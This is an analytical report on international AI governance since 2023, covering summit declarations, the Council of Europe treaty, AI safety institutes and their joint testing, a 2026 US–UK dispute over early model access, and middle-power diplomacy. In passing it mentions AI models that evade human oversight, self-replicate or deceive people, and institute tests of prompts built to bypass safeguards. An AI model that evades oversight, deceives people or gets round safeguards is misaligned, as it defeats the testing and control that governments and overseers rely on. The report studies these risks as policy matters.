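The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, negotiated a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Nine states and the European Union signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain and Israel. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

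*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven states outside the organization helped negotiate the convention. They included neither China nor any African state. Even if all 46 members and the eleven outsiders signed, the total would be 57, short of 64. Entry into force, Finnemore and Sikkink's treaty-based proxy for a critical mass, means little here because the convention needs only five ratifications.

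Unlike the summit texts, the convention binds states that ratify it, but it contains no rule on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues point out that it covers AI systems in general and does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. A state could comply fully without asking any developer to test a model.

### Did governments trade precision for breadth?

The clearest sign of a trade-off between how many countries sign a text and how far it goes comes from Bletchley, where two texts came from the same host in the same week. The day after all 28 countries signed the declaration, a smaller group went further at the leaders' session. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union recognized their growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" and agreed that tests should take place before and after release.

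Six months later, ministers from 27 countries adopted a softer version in Seoul, nearly tripling the number of countries behind outside evaluation. In the texts published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), they recognized their role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. This wording does not require any evaluation to take place, and the ministers left out the requirement that outside tests come before release.

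In Paris, governments included "safe" in a list of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". They commended the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' commitments, but did not mention frontier models or testing. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments recognized the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and noted a collection of technical tools that anyone could adopt.

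A larger group can still agree on something fairly specific, at least when officials draft it for a technical discussion and China is not among the signatories. In Seoul, the 27 ministers agreed on a longer and more specific text on testing than the ten leaders did, even though the leaders represented the same ten countries that had agreed on outside evaluations at Bletchley. The ministers also described dangers in more detail, including help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

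The hosts' aims also explain some of the change. France and India wanted to discuss access, jobs and development, and might have said little about testing even at a meeting of ten countries. Many governments that signed in New Delhi need affordable computing more urgently than a rule for laboratories in California. Nobody asked them to consider the testing norm, so they may not have rejected it.

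One promise from Seoul does suggest a loss of momentum. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as one of the meeting's main results. Governments neither adopted thresholds nor mentioned the plan in the Paris statement.

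### The United States and China

The United States and China are both critical states for independent testing, because their companies build most of the leading models. Both governments signed the texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, which covered testing in general terms or not at all. Of the two, only the United States supported the Bletchley leaders' statement and the Seoul texts, and only China signed in Paris. They have never both endorsed any of these texts that deals with outside evaluation of frontier models.

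China's record is harder to interpret than a "No" in a table suggests. The leaders' session at Bletchley was for a small group of governments, which spoke of cooperating with others that had "aligned interests", so China's absence was not a refusal. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, regarded China's signature the day before as an achievement because it gave the two sides a common language for discussing their shared interests. That was reasonable in 2023, but they had not agreed on a common rule, and China's name is also missing from the ministerial statement in Seoul.

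The refusals in Paris are more informative, because the United States and Britain chose not to sign a text they had been offered. Reuters reported that Washington did not immediately give a reason. JD Vance's speech against excessive regulation was the closest thing to an explanation. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". HRD reported that another British spokesperson complained that the text had too little practical substance on global governance.

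Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* describes the statement as weakened by the absence of Britain and the United States. The absences did weaken it diplomatically, but they don't show that either government rejected independent testing, which the statement didn't cover. Britain's stated objection was that the text did too little, and a supporter of strong rules could agree. The American objection came closer to challenging the norm itself, since Vance questioned whether governments should restrain developers in this way at all.

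CSIS predicted in 2023 that Britain would find it hard to diverge enough from the United States to act as an independent arbiter. The absence of both countries from the Paris list fits that prediction, but the reasons their governments gave do not. The other eight of the ten countries that had backed outside testing at Bletchley all signed in Paris, including allies such as Canada, Japan and Australia. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed at Bletchley, are missing from the Paris list too.

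A year later the United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi, but the text had changed. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and had called for reflection on human rights and gender equality. The New Delhi declaration includes none of this and refers instead to respect for national sovereignty. The governments that wanted American support seem to have moved towards Washington's position, rather than Washington towards theirs. Counting signatures alone would therefore overstate how well the case fits the life cycle's prediction that isolated holdouts return to the group.

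The United States and China have agreed once on human control of AI, on a narrow point. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both critical states made this commitment, but it did not restrict what any AI company could build or sell.

### Falling support at the military AI summits

A separate series of summits covers military uses of AI. It is not evidence for or against a norm on testing commercial models, and governments in Paris expressly limited their statement to civilian uses. The series is still a useful comparison because its subject has changed less from host to host.

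| Military AI summit | States endorsing at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Close to a third of UN members gave their support at the first two meetings. At the third, support fell to less than a fifth, although 85 countries attended. China dropped out first, followed by the United States, which resembles Granovetter's "reverse bandwagon".

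But the documents also became more demanding. In The Hague, states issued a general call for responsible military use of AI. In A Coruña, they considered about twenty principles, including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and testing. Some governments that liked the general idea may have objected to the details. Britain, France, Germany and Canada endorsed the A Coruña text even though the United States did not, so allies following Washington's lead does not fully explain the fall in endorsements.

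Support for less demanding texts remained broad between the last two summits. In December 2024 about 160 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI that mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report. The drop from 61 to 35 endorsements therefore probably reflects both a loss of great-power support and a text that demanded more of its signatories. Each count dates from around the time of its summit, and governments can endorse such texts later.

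### What middle powers have put into law

A government can sign a vague declaration abroad and still pass a strict law at home, so signatures may understate support for a norm. Schwab and colleagues looked for such laws in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer: the European Union and nineteen countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI, the broad class of models that includes frontier models, and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They then divided these into provisions, usually one for each section of a document, and sorted the provisions into four areas:

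- assessment of risks to whole sectors or societies
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches or serious incidents
- reporting of serious incidents

When a complete search found nothing in an area, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence". Most inventories of AI policy omit this step, so a country with no rule looks the same as one that nobody has checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

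Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies, codes and bills that have not passed. Definitions matter most in binding instruments, yet only five of the twenty binding instruments define general-purpose AI, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones.

The gap is widest for evaluation, the area closest to the testing norm. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Two of these apply to the company that built the model. One, in the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law.

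Schwab and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The two statements are hard to reconcile as written. The likely explanation is that the Korean article requires companies only to try to have high-impact AI certified. If so, Korea is a partial exception, because its law is binding but the duty is weak.

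Even the European rule falls short of the full norm, because developers can satisfy it without an outside tester. Across the sample, 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions allow self-assessment and only 30 provide for an independent third party; some allow either. Most of the provisions specify a kind of test but not what would count as failing it. No jurisdiction in the study legally requires independent testing of a frontier model before release.

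Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to the danger of losing control of an AI system. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates prohibit AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and about switches that can stop a system immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice has developers agree not to proceed in some circumstances. Each approach uses a different threshold. This variation is close to what Acharya calls localization, and it lets all four governments claim to support human control without agreeing on whether a particular system is under it.

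Countries can endorse international statements on AI without adopting binding rules of their own. Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, and it will host the next summit, but the researchers found no Swiss provision on evaluating general-purpose models. South Africa, which signed in Paris, had no provisions in any of the four areas after its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

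The 22% figure has limits. A ministry that publishes a long guide adds many non-binding provisions, which lowers the percentage even if the country's laws are strict. The researchers also based their categories partly on EU law, so the European Union was likely to score well. Non-binding guidance can also have force in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The finding about developers is more reliable than the percentage, because a single clear duty outside the European Union would have refuted it.

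The missing laws are not necessarily broken promises. In the Bletchley leaders' statement, governments accepted a role in outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries", and most of them had no such models. Australia, for example, has no such laboratories to regulate, so it did not break its word by not passing a law. The promise mattered most for the United States, which also has no federal law requiring outside tests before release.

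The mapping therefore shows limited agreement rather than hypocrisy. Many governments now accept, in similar terms, that somebody should assess and test powerful models. But they rarely require this of the companies that could do it, and they disagree on what a satisfactory result would be.

### Is three years too short?

A defender of the life-cycle theory could reply that this is normal for the emergence stage. Women's suffrage spent about eighty years in that stage. Even the land mine campaign, one of the fastest on record, would have looked weak after three years. Campaigners founded their international coalition in 1992, and Belgium became the first country to ban mines by law in 1995. More than 120 governments signed the treaty two and a half years later.

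The defender could add that soft rules often come first. Governments need people who know how to test a model before they can sensibly require a test. Schwab and colleagues found that states were building the capacity to evaluate faster than they were creating duties, and cited an argument that voluntary practice can become a shared standard. In 2023, CSIS quoted a policymaker who similarly expected like-minded countries to agree on basic principles first and then extend them to a larger group.

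Whether a norm has reached a tipping point depends on the direction of change as well as on time. A growing number of governments joined the land mine campaign in support of the same specific ban. With AI, the number of signatories rose while the commitment to outside testing weakened and then disappeared from the two largest summits. The policymaker's like-minded group did bring in others, but without the strict part of its agreement.

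The appeal led by Finland and Norway returned to testing in stronger terms and had 20 supporters on its first day. Even if none of them had been among the 27 in Seoul, the two groups would total 47, short of 64, and that total counts two rather different commitments as one.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted laws that would require developers to evaluate their models, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, and the government that took office in March has not supported it.

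The argument that it is too early to judge a norm can excuse any failure unless the people making it set a deadline. The land mine campaign took about five years from its founding to a treaty, and the same period counted from the Bletchley summit ends in November 2028. If a norm of independent testing before release is on its way to tipping, around 64 states should support it by then, in those words or stricter ones. They should include the United States or China, and that country's support should last through a change of leader or policy. If more states join only when governments weaken the text again, the extra time will not have brought the norm closer to tipping.

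## Why did governments copy the AI safety institute, and what did they copy?

Few governments require anyone to test frontier models, but at least eleven, counting the European Union, have a body whose job is to test AI systems or study their risks. The AI safety institute is therefore the best candidate for a norm cascade in AI governance. Governments mostly copied its name, its technical role and its lack of legal powers. Early access to unreleased models, which makes the British institute valuable, was much harder to copy.

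### One design, many versions

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their main work was safety evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do in areas such as hacking or biological weapons. They also did research, helped write technical standards and cooperated with other governments.

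| Body | Created or announced | Legal basis and published resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Directorate of the technology ministry; about $80 million a year | None |
| US centre (now CAISSI) | November 2023 | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency; $10 million a year | None |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision and AI Act; more than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
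| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Part of a public agency for information technology | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Existing university centre, which received S$50 million in 2022 | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Programme of the industry ministry; C$50 million over five years | None |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Part of a public research institute; has a basis in the AI law since January 2026 | None of its own |
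| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Group of universities under a government programme | None |
| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | Existing state bodies working together, with no new legal entity | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Association of existing universities and institutes | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Part of the industry department; A$29.9 million | None |

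Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* estimates the British budget and puts American funding at about an eighth of it. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, therefore spends far less on this work than Britain, which depends on their products.

The EU AI Office is the exception in the last column because it enforces a law. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has hardly any enforcement record yet.

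Ten states and the European Union are far short of the minimum for a tipping point, which is one-third of states. That comparison is a little unfair, since many countries could not staff an institute even if they wanted one. Adoption also has not sped up, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a cascade. The table lists five new bodies in 2024 and four in 2025.

### Why did they copy it?

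Governments may have copied the British institute because they wanted to look like responsible AI powers or because they saw that it worked. They may also have hoped for access to companies and to the network of institutes, or responded to encouragement from the British and American governments. Cabinet papers and budget requests would be the best evidence, because they would show what officials told ministers before each decision. Public founding documents are less useful, since a government will give a respectable reason in them even if its real reason was different.

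A typical example is the network's mission statement of November 2024, which Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The members call themselves technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks, which fits all four explanations. But the statement also lists the founders as safety institutes "and government mandated offices", so a country could join without an institute.

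Australia joined the network a year before it announced an institute of its own. India has had an institute since 2025 but is not among the ten members listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So neither country can have founded its institute mainly to join the network.

Access to companies is more plausible, though it tends to come late. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the Japanese institute in October 2025, about twenty months after the institute opened. A government can also get information second-hand. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement under which the British and Australian institutes share information on what frontier models can do and may exchange staff. Australia can therefore learn from British tests even if no developer gives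 it a model.

The first governments to copy Britain's AI safety institute had its plan to learn from but no results, so proven success can't explain their decision. Japan's prime minister announced his country's institute in December 2023, when the British one had been open for only a few weeks and had not yet published any tests of a model.

There is better evidence of learning since then. In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She has an interest in promoting her own department's work, but other governments have also adopted the institute's tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*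 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. This shows that they learned how to test models from Britain, but not that they decided to have an institute because Britain's had succeeded.

Encouragement also mattered. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that foreign governments often had British help in setting up their institutes. At Seoul in May 2024, ten states and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and Canada and South Korea opened institutes that November. But Germany and Italy also signed, and they have no seats of their own in the network. American enthusiasm faded after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The French and Indian announcements came within two weeks of his inauguration, too soon to show whether governments would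 continue without American support. Australia's decision ten months later is better evidence that they could.

The wish for legitimacy best explains the timing. Singapore named its institute in the month of the Seoul summit, India and France announced theirs less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and China presented its association in Paris. China's case is the strongest evidence because it had no British or American sponsor and no prospect of testing American models before their release. Its association gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. Singapore, France and China all relied on existing bodies, which would make sense if they needed something to show at a summit. But summits also give officials a deadline for things they already want to do, and reusing existing staff is sensible when few people know how to test a model.

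Most governments therefore seem to have copied the institute to gain legitimacy, with British and American encouragement in the first year. Learning explains more of what the institutes have done since. The evidence is circumstantial, and the mix of the four motives probably varied by country.

### From "safety" to "security" and "super intelligence"

In February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That was mostly true of its work on the most dangerous capabilities, which it had tested from the start and still tests.

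The Trump administration went further that June by turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In September 2026 the centre's name changed again after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order changed the government's vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers.

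According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's duties include familiar safety work, namely evaluating the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. The centre also has to assess foreign competitors' systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The American member of the network therefore has instructions to resist rules that other members' governments might want to base on the network's joint work.

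The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The members did not say that they wanted to keep the United States in, but the Trump administration was unlikely to object to "measurement, evaluation and science".

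Localization, contestation and decay each describe part of this history. Localization applies best to countries that imported the idea and kept the word "safety". Singapore's institute, for instance, studies how to test a whole AI system as people use it, not just the model. This makes sense for a country that mostly buys its models from others. Britain did not import the idea, so it was narrowing its own policy when it renamed its institute.

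In the United States the change was contestation, because Lutnick disputed whether the safety norm was a proper aim for the government, not how to apply it. Yet in May 2026 his centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the administration's AI plan. The administration therefore rejected the institute's stated purpose but expanded its main practice of testing models.

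There are also signs of decay. Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and his successor left after a few months. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST does still list an assessment of a Chinese model released in June, and it has announced guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But tests do little to reassure other countries if the results aren't published.

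### What the institutes have tested together

The members of the network tried to find out whether teams in different countries could test the same model and get comparable results. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is about 40% for ten attempts. One institute could report that the model nearly always fails and another that it often succeeds, and both would be right. The wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use and the rules for scoring an answer can all have similar effects.

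The network has published three joint exercises. Britain, the United States and Singapore led a pilot for the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model adds things that are not in the text it was given. The pilot was mainly a rehearsal of testing methods and did not cover risks such as biological weapons.

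Singapore led the next exercise in February 2025. It compared the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. People and an AI model graded the answers. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some cases than in others. The testers concluded that literal translation was not enough and that human graders needed clearer instructions. A model that an English-speaking team considers safe may therefore be less safe in other languages, which gives countries a practical reason to run their own tests.

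The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' scores. They faced a difficulty that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor described to Associated Press: a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

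Every member of the network except the United States took part in the last two exercises. None of the three exercises tested an unreleased frontier model. The closest equivalent was a bilateral effort in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul again and completed its first guidance on best practice, intended for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's summary covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep useful records. Canada's institute also argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, except details that could help an attacker or let developers train a model on the answers. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or computing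 power to decide first what result would change a decision. The guidance is useful technical work, but it doesn't define what counts as an unacceptable result, a question governments had hoped to settle before the Paris summit.

### Who decides what the testers see?

The British institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, because it has no legal power to demand one. This voluntary arrangement seemed to work well until 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. But in September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to organizations in the United States.

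On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted time to secure American systems first. That motive is reasonable when a model can find unknown software weaknesses, and a delay is less drastic than a ban.

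An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Either the British institute's early test of Astra followed an American one, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. It is also unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that Anthropic declined to submit it, but the company may have done so at the government's request.

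The United States reversed its position on 11 October, and the next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. Those days run from Politico's report to the reversal and leave out the earlier period when the institute already lacked Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

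NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited King Charles's meeting with AI executives with helping to bring it about. Few other governments could rely on such connections. Narayan warned that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it could not stop the American government from forbidding them to comply. The developers might also leave the British market or release their models there later. The European Union has the same difficulty despite its stronger powers, because its AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. The Act may never apply to a model available only to American organizations.

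Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should respond by doing more of the work that needs no privileged access, such as maintaining Inspect as a common standard, helping British testing firms and studying ways to verify agreements on AI. The institute would then be more secure but would give up part of what distinguished it from a university laboratory.

### Is government testing now routine?

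Government testing meets one criterion for internalization, because the institutes in Britain and the United States have survived changes of government. A Conservative prime minister created the British one, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Donald Trump kept the American one after campaigning against Joe Biden's AI policy, and more developers have agreed to work with it under him than under Biden. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. A company might support a weak voluntary tester because it prefers one to a regulator, but it would not need to if it expected government testing to disappear.

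The habit is strongest among the testers, who use some of the same software, exchange staff and are starting to agree on what a competent evaluation involves. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to turn norms into routine in this way, although three years is too short for a profession to train many people.

Developers have not gone as far. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outside firms that the companies choose. The British and American governments also run tests, so "entirely" is too strong, but those tests also depend on the companies' consent. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit the access of the independent firms they praise, or stop using them.

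In the September 2026 dispute, the White House, British officials and Anthropic all behaved as if a developer's own government had the first claim to test a model and anyone else needed that government's permission. This is the part of the norm closest to being routine. The White House insisted on testing frontier models first, but did not argue that governments should not test them. British officials treated the loss of access as a problem to solve with Washington, and Anthropic appears to have followed the American request without objecting in public.

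## Which middle powers acted as catalyst, facilitator or manager on AI?

Britain set up the AI institute that other governments copied, yet in September 2026 it lost early access to some American models until the US government reversed its decision. Niche diplomacy is a theory about what middle powers can achieve despite this kind of dependence. Since 2023, several of them have started AI initiatives or built coalitions to support them. Britain, Japan and Singapore have also taken on some of the permanent work that follows, but none of the three runs a system that checks what developers do.

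### Why a state picks a niche

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, popularized the term "niche diplomacy". His reasoning was partly about budgets. A country with a modest diplomatic service cannot follow every issue, so it should concentrate on the few where its effort will be worthwhile. Evans thought this worked only if the country had an opening left by larger powers, enough officials to follow the matter through, ideas of its own, and credibility. Credibility depends on looking independent of the great powers and doing at home what the country asks of others.

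Accounts of middle powers' motives differ. The Global Summitry Project's *Middle Powers and Middle Power Diplomacy* attributes to Evans the view that middle powers believe in cooperating on global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach every country whether or not it helped pay for them. It also describes "hedging", in which middle powers spread their ties so that they depend less on the United States and China. Either motive could lead a country to ask for international AI rules, so we can't infer its motive from a speech in favour of them.

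Cooper, Higgott and Nossal compared Australia and Canada in *Relocating Middle Powers* and divided leadership into three roles.

| Role | What the state does | What it needs | What would show that a state played the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Starts an initiative and looks for followers | An idea, a leader's attention and a few good drafters | Other states respond to a proposal that nobody else was making |
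| Facilitator | Plans meetings, sets priorities and builds the coalition | Diplomats in many capitals, and trust | States or companies join because of its recruiting or its compromises |
| Manager | Builds an institution or set of rules and keeps it working | Permanent staff, money and a way to settle disputes | The work continues after the founding leader or host has moved on |

Cooper's edited volume *Niche Diplomacy* (1997) extended the discussion to countries such as Malaysia and Turkey.

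The claim that skill can substitute for force rests on the political scientist Oran Young's distinction between leaders who turn material power into bargaining leverage and those who lead by negotiating skill or ideas. Most governments in a complicated negotiation cannot write a workable text, so a country that brings a good draft has more influence than its size would suggest. Weakness can also help, because other governments have less reason to fear that a small sponsor will exploit the result.

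British testers may change an American decision by telling officials something they did not know about a model. But technical skill is a poor substitute for force once a powerful state has decided to refuse, and the testers cannot make American officials accept a rule that they think would make the United States lose its lead.

### How to avoid a circular answer

Defining middle powers by their behaviour is circular, and definitions that start from size can have the same problem. The Global Summitry Project starts with size, economic and military weight, and ambition, but adds that the practice of middle-power diplomacy will further show which states belong. Under that rule, a country that did nothing could drop out of the category, and no one using the theory would have to explain the country's inaction.

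One remedy is to choose the list of middle powers before looking at what each state did. Mexico, Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam are on the project's list, but none of them convened an event in the chronology above. Medium size alone therefore does not produce this kind of diplomacy. The states that led had something more specific, such as technical staff, a turn chairing an international group, or a head of government who cared about AI.

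The other remedy is to apply the three roles to every state, including great powers. The United States acted as a facilitator when it convened the first meeting of the safety institutes' network, although it is not a middle power under any definition.

### Britain and Japan start things in 2023

Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in Washington in June 2023, so he had American goodwill before he invited most of the other guests. His government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which gave it expertise to offer. He also invited China despite objections within his own party. Evans would have considered all of this catalytic work. The UK government's announcement of the declaration listed a "forward process" for scientific collaboration among the summit's objectives. South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

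Japan had started the Hiroshima Process a month earlier, while it chaired the G7. Britain wanted China to take part in its initiative, which concentrated on severe risks, while Japan worked first with rich democracies on a code of conduct.

Japan then did more than Britain to give its initiative a lasting institutional basis. It helped bring in the OECD to run the reporting, and in May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of about fifty countries and regions. The Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI* shows this facilitation continuing between large summits. A Norwegian delegation went to Tokyo for the Friends Group, and Japan arranged a follow-up conference in Oslo.

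A wider membership also brings other concerns onto the agenda. In the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a representative raised AI-enabled fraud as a problem Norway could not solve alone. Fraud already harms many people, and smaller states have good reason to want help with it, but a forum that takes it up has less time for testing frontier models.

### What the other hosts and sponsors did

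**South Korea** was a facilitator in May 2024, when it co-hosted a summit with Britain. According to the UK government, participants in the leaders' session agreed that their institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor specific incidents. South Korea also kept ministers and companies involved through separate texts with different provisions for each. Credit is hard to divide between the two hosts because the summit continued a meeting that Britain had designed. South Korea has remained involved, though, and the network met there again in July 2026.

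**France** has repeatedly convened talks on AI without getting the participants to agree. Emmanuel Macron initiated the Paris summit, which was expected to draw about 1,000 representatives from business and government, according to the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*. The United States and Britain did not support the summit's main text. At the G7 in June 2026, Macron promised a platform where "a few democracies" would set common standards and said they would finalize the work in September, according to Médias24's *Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. The Paris Call followed in November, but most G7 members had not signed it by the end of the day it was launched.

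France helped create one lasting body at its 2025 summit, the Current AI foundation, which began with about $400 million in commitments. The foundation supports AI for public purposes and does not oversee developers.

**India** wanted the New Delhi summit to serve developing countries. A broker carries one side's demands to the other and returns with a concession, so whether India acted as a broker for these countries depends on what they obtained. India gained a very wide membership and put affordable access to AI ahead of safety, which was closer to what many poorer governments wanted. It also persuaded frontier companies to make broad commitments to study AI's effects, as Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* notes. But the declaration left access to voluntary arrangements, and South Africa and Nigeria did not endorse it.

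India set out to broaden the discussion and did so, which makes it a facilitator, though on access rather than on frontier safety. The Mint opinion piece calls the declaration a "non-binding hymn to cooperation" and says New Delhi should have been a turning point for middle powers. This criticism judges India by a goal it had not adopted.

**Singapore** has concentrated on technical agreement, the closest match to Evans's idea of a niche. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, who produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Scientists can agree on what to study without agreeing on what to prohibit, so rivals could take part with little political risk. Singapore's institute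 also led or helped lead all three of the network's joint tests, and this recurring organizational work makes Singapore a manager in a small way.

Singapore became more ambitious in September 2026, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards like the one on climate change, according to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and procedures and leave the more demanding obligations for later protocols. He also suggested an international institution to set common technical standards.

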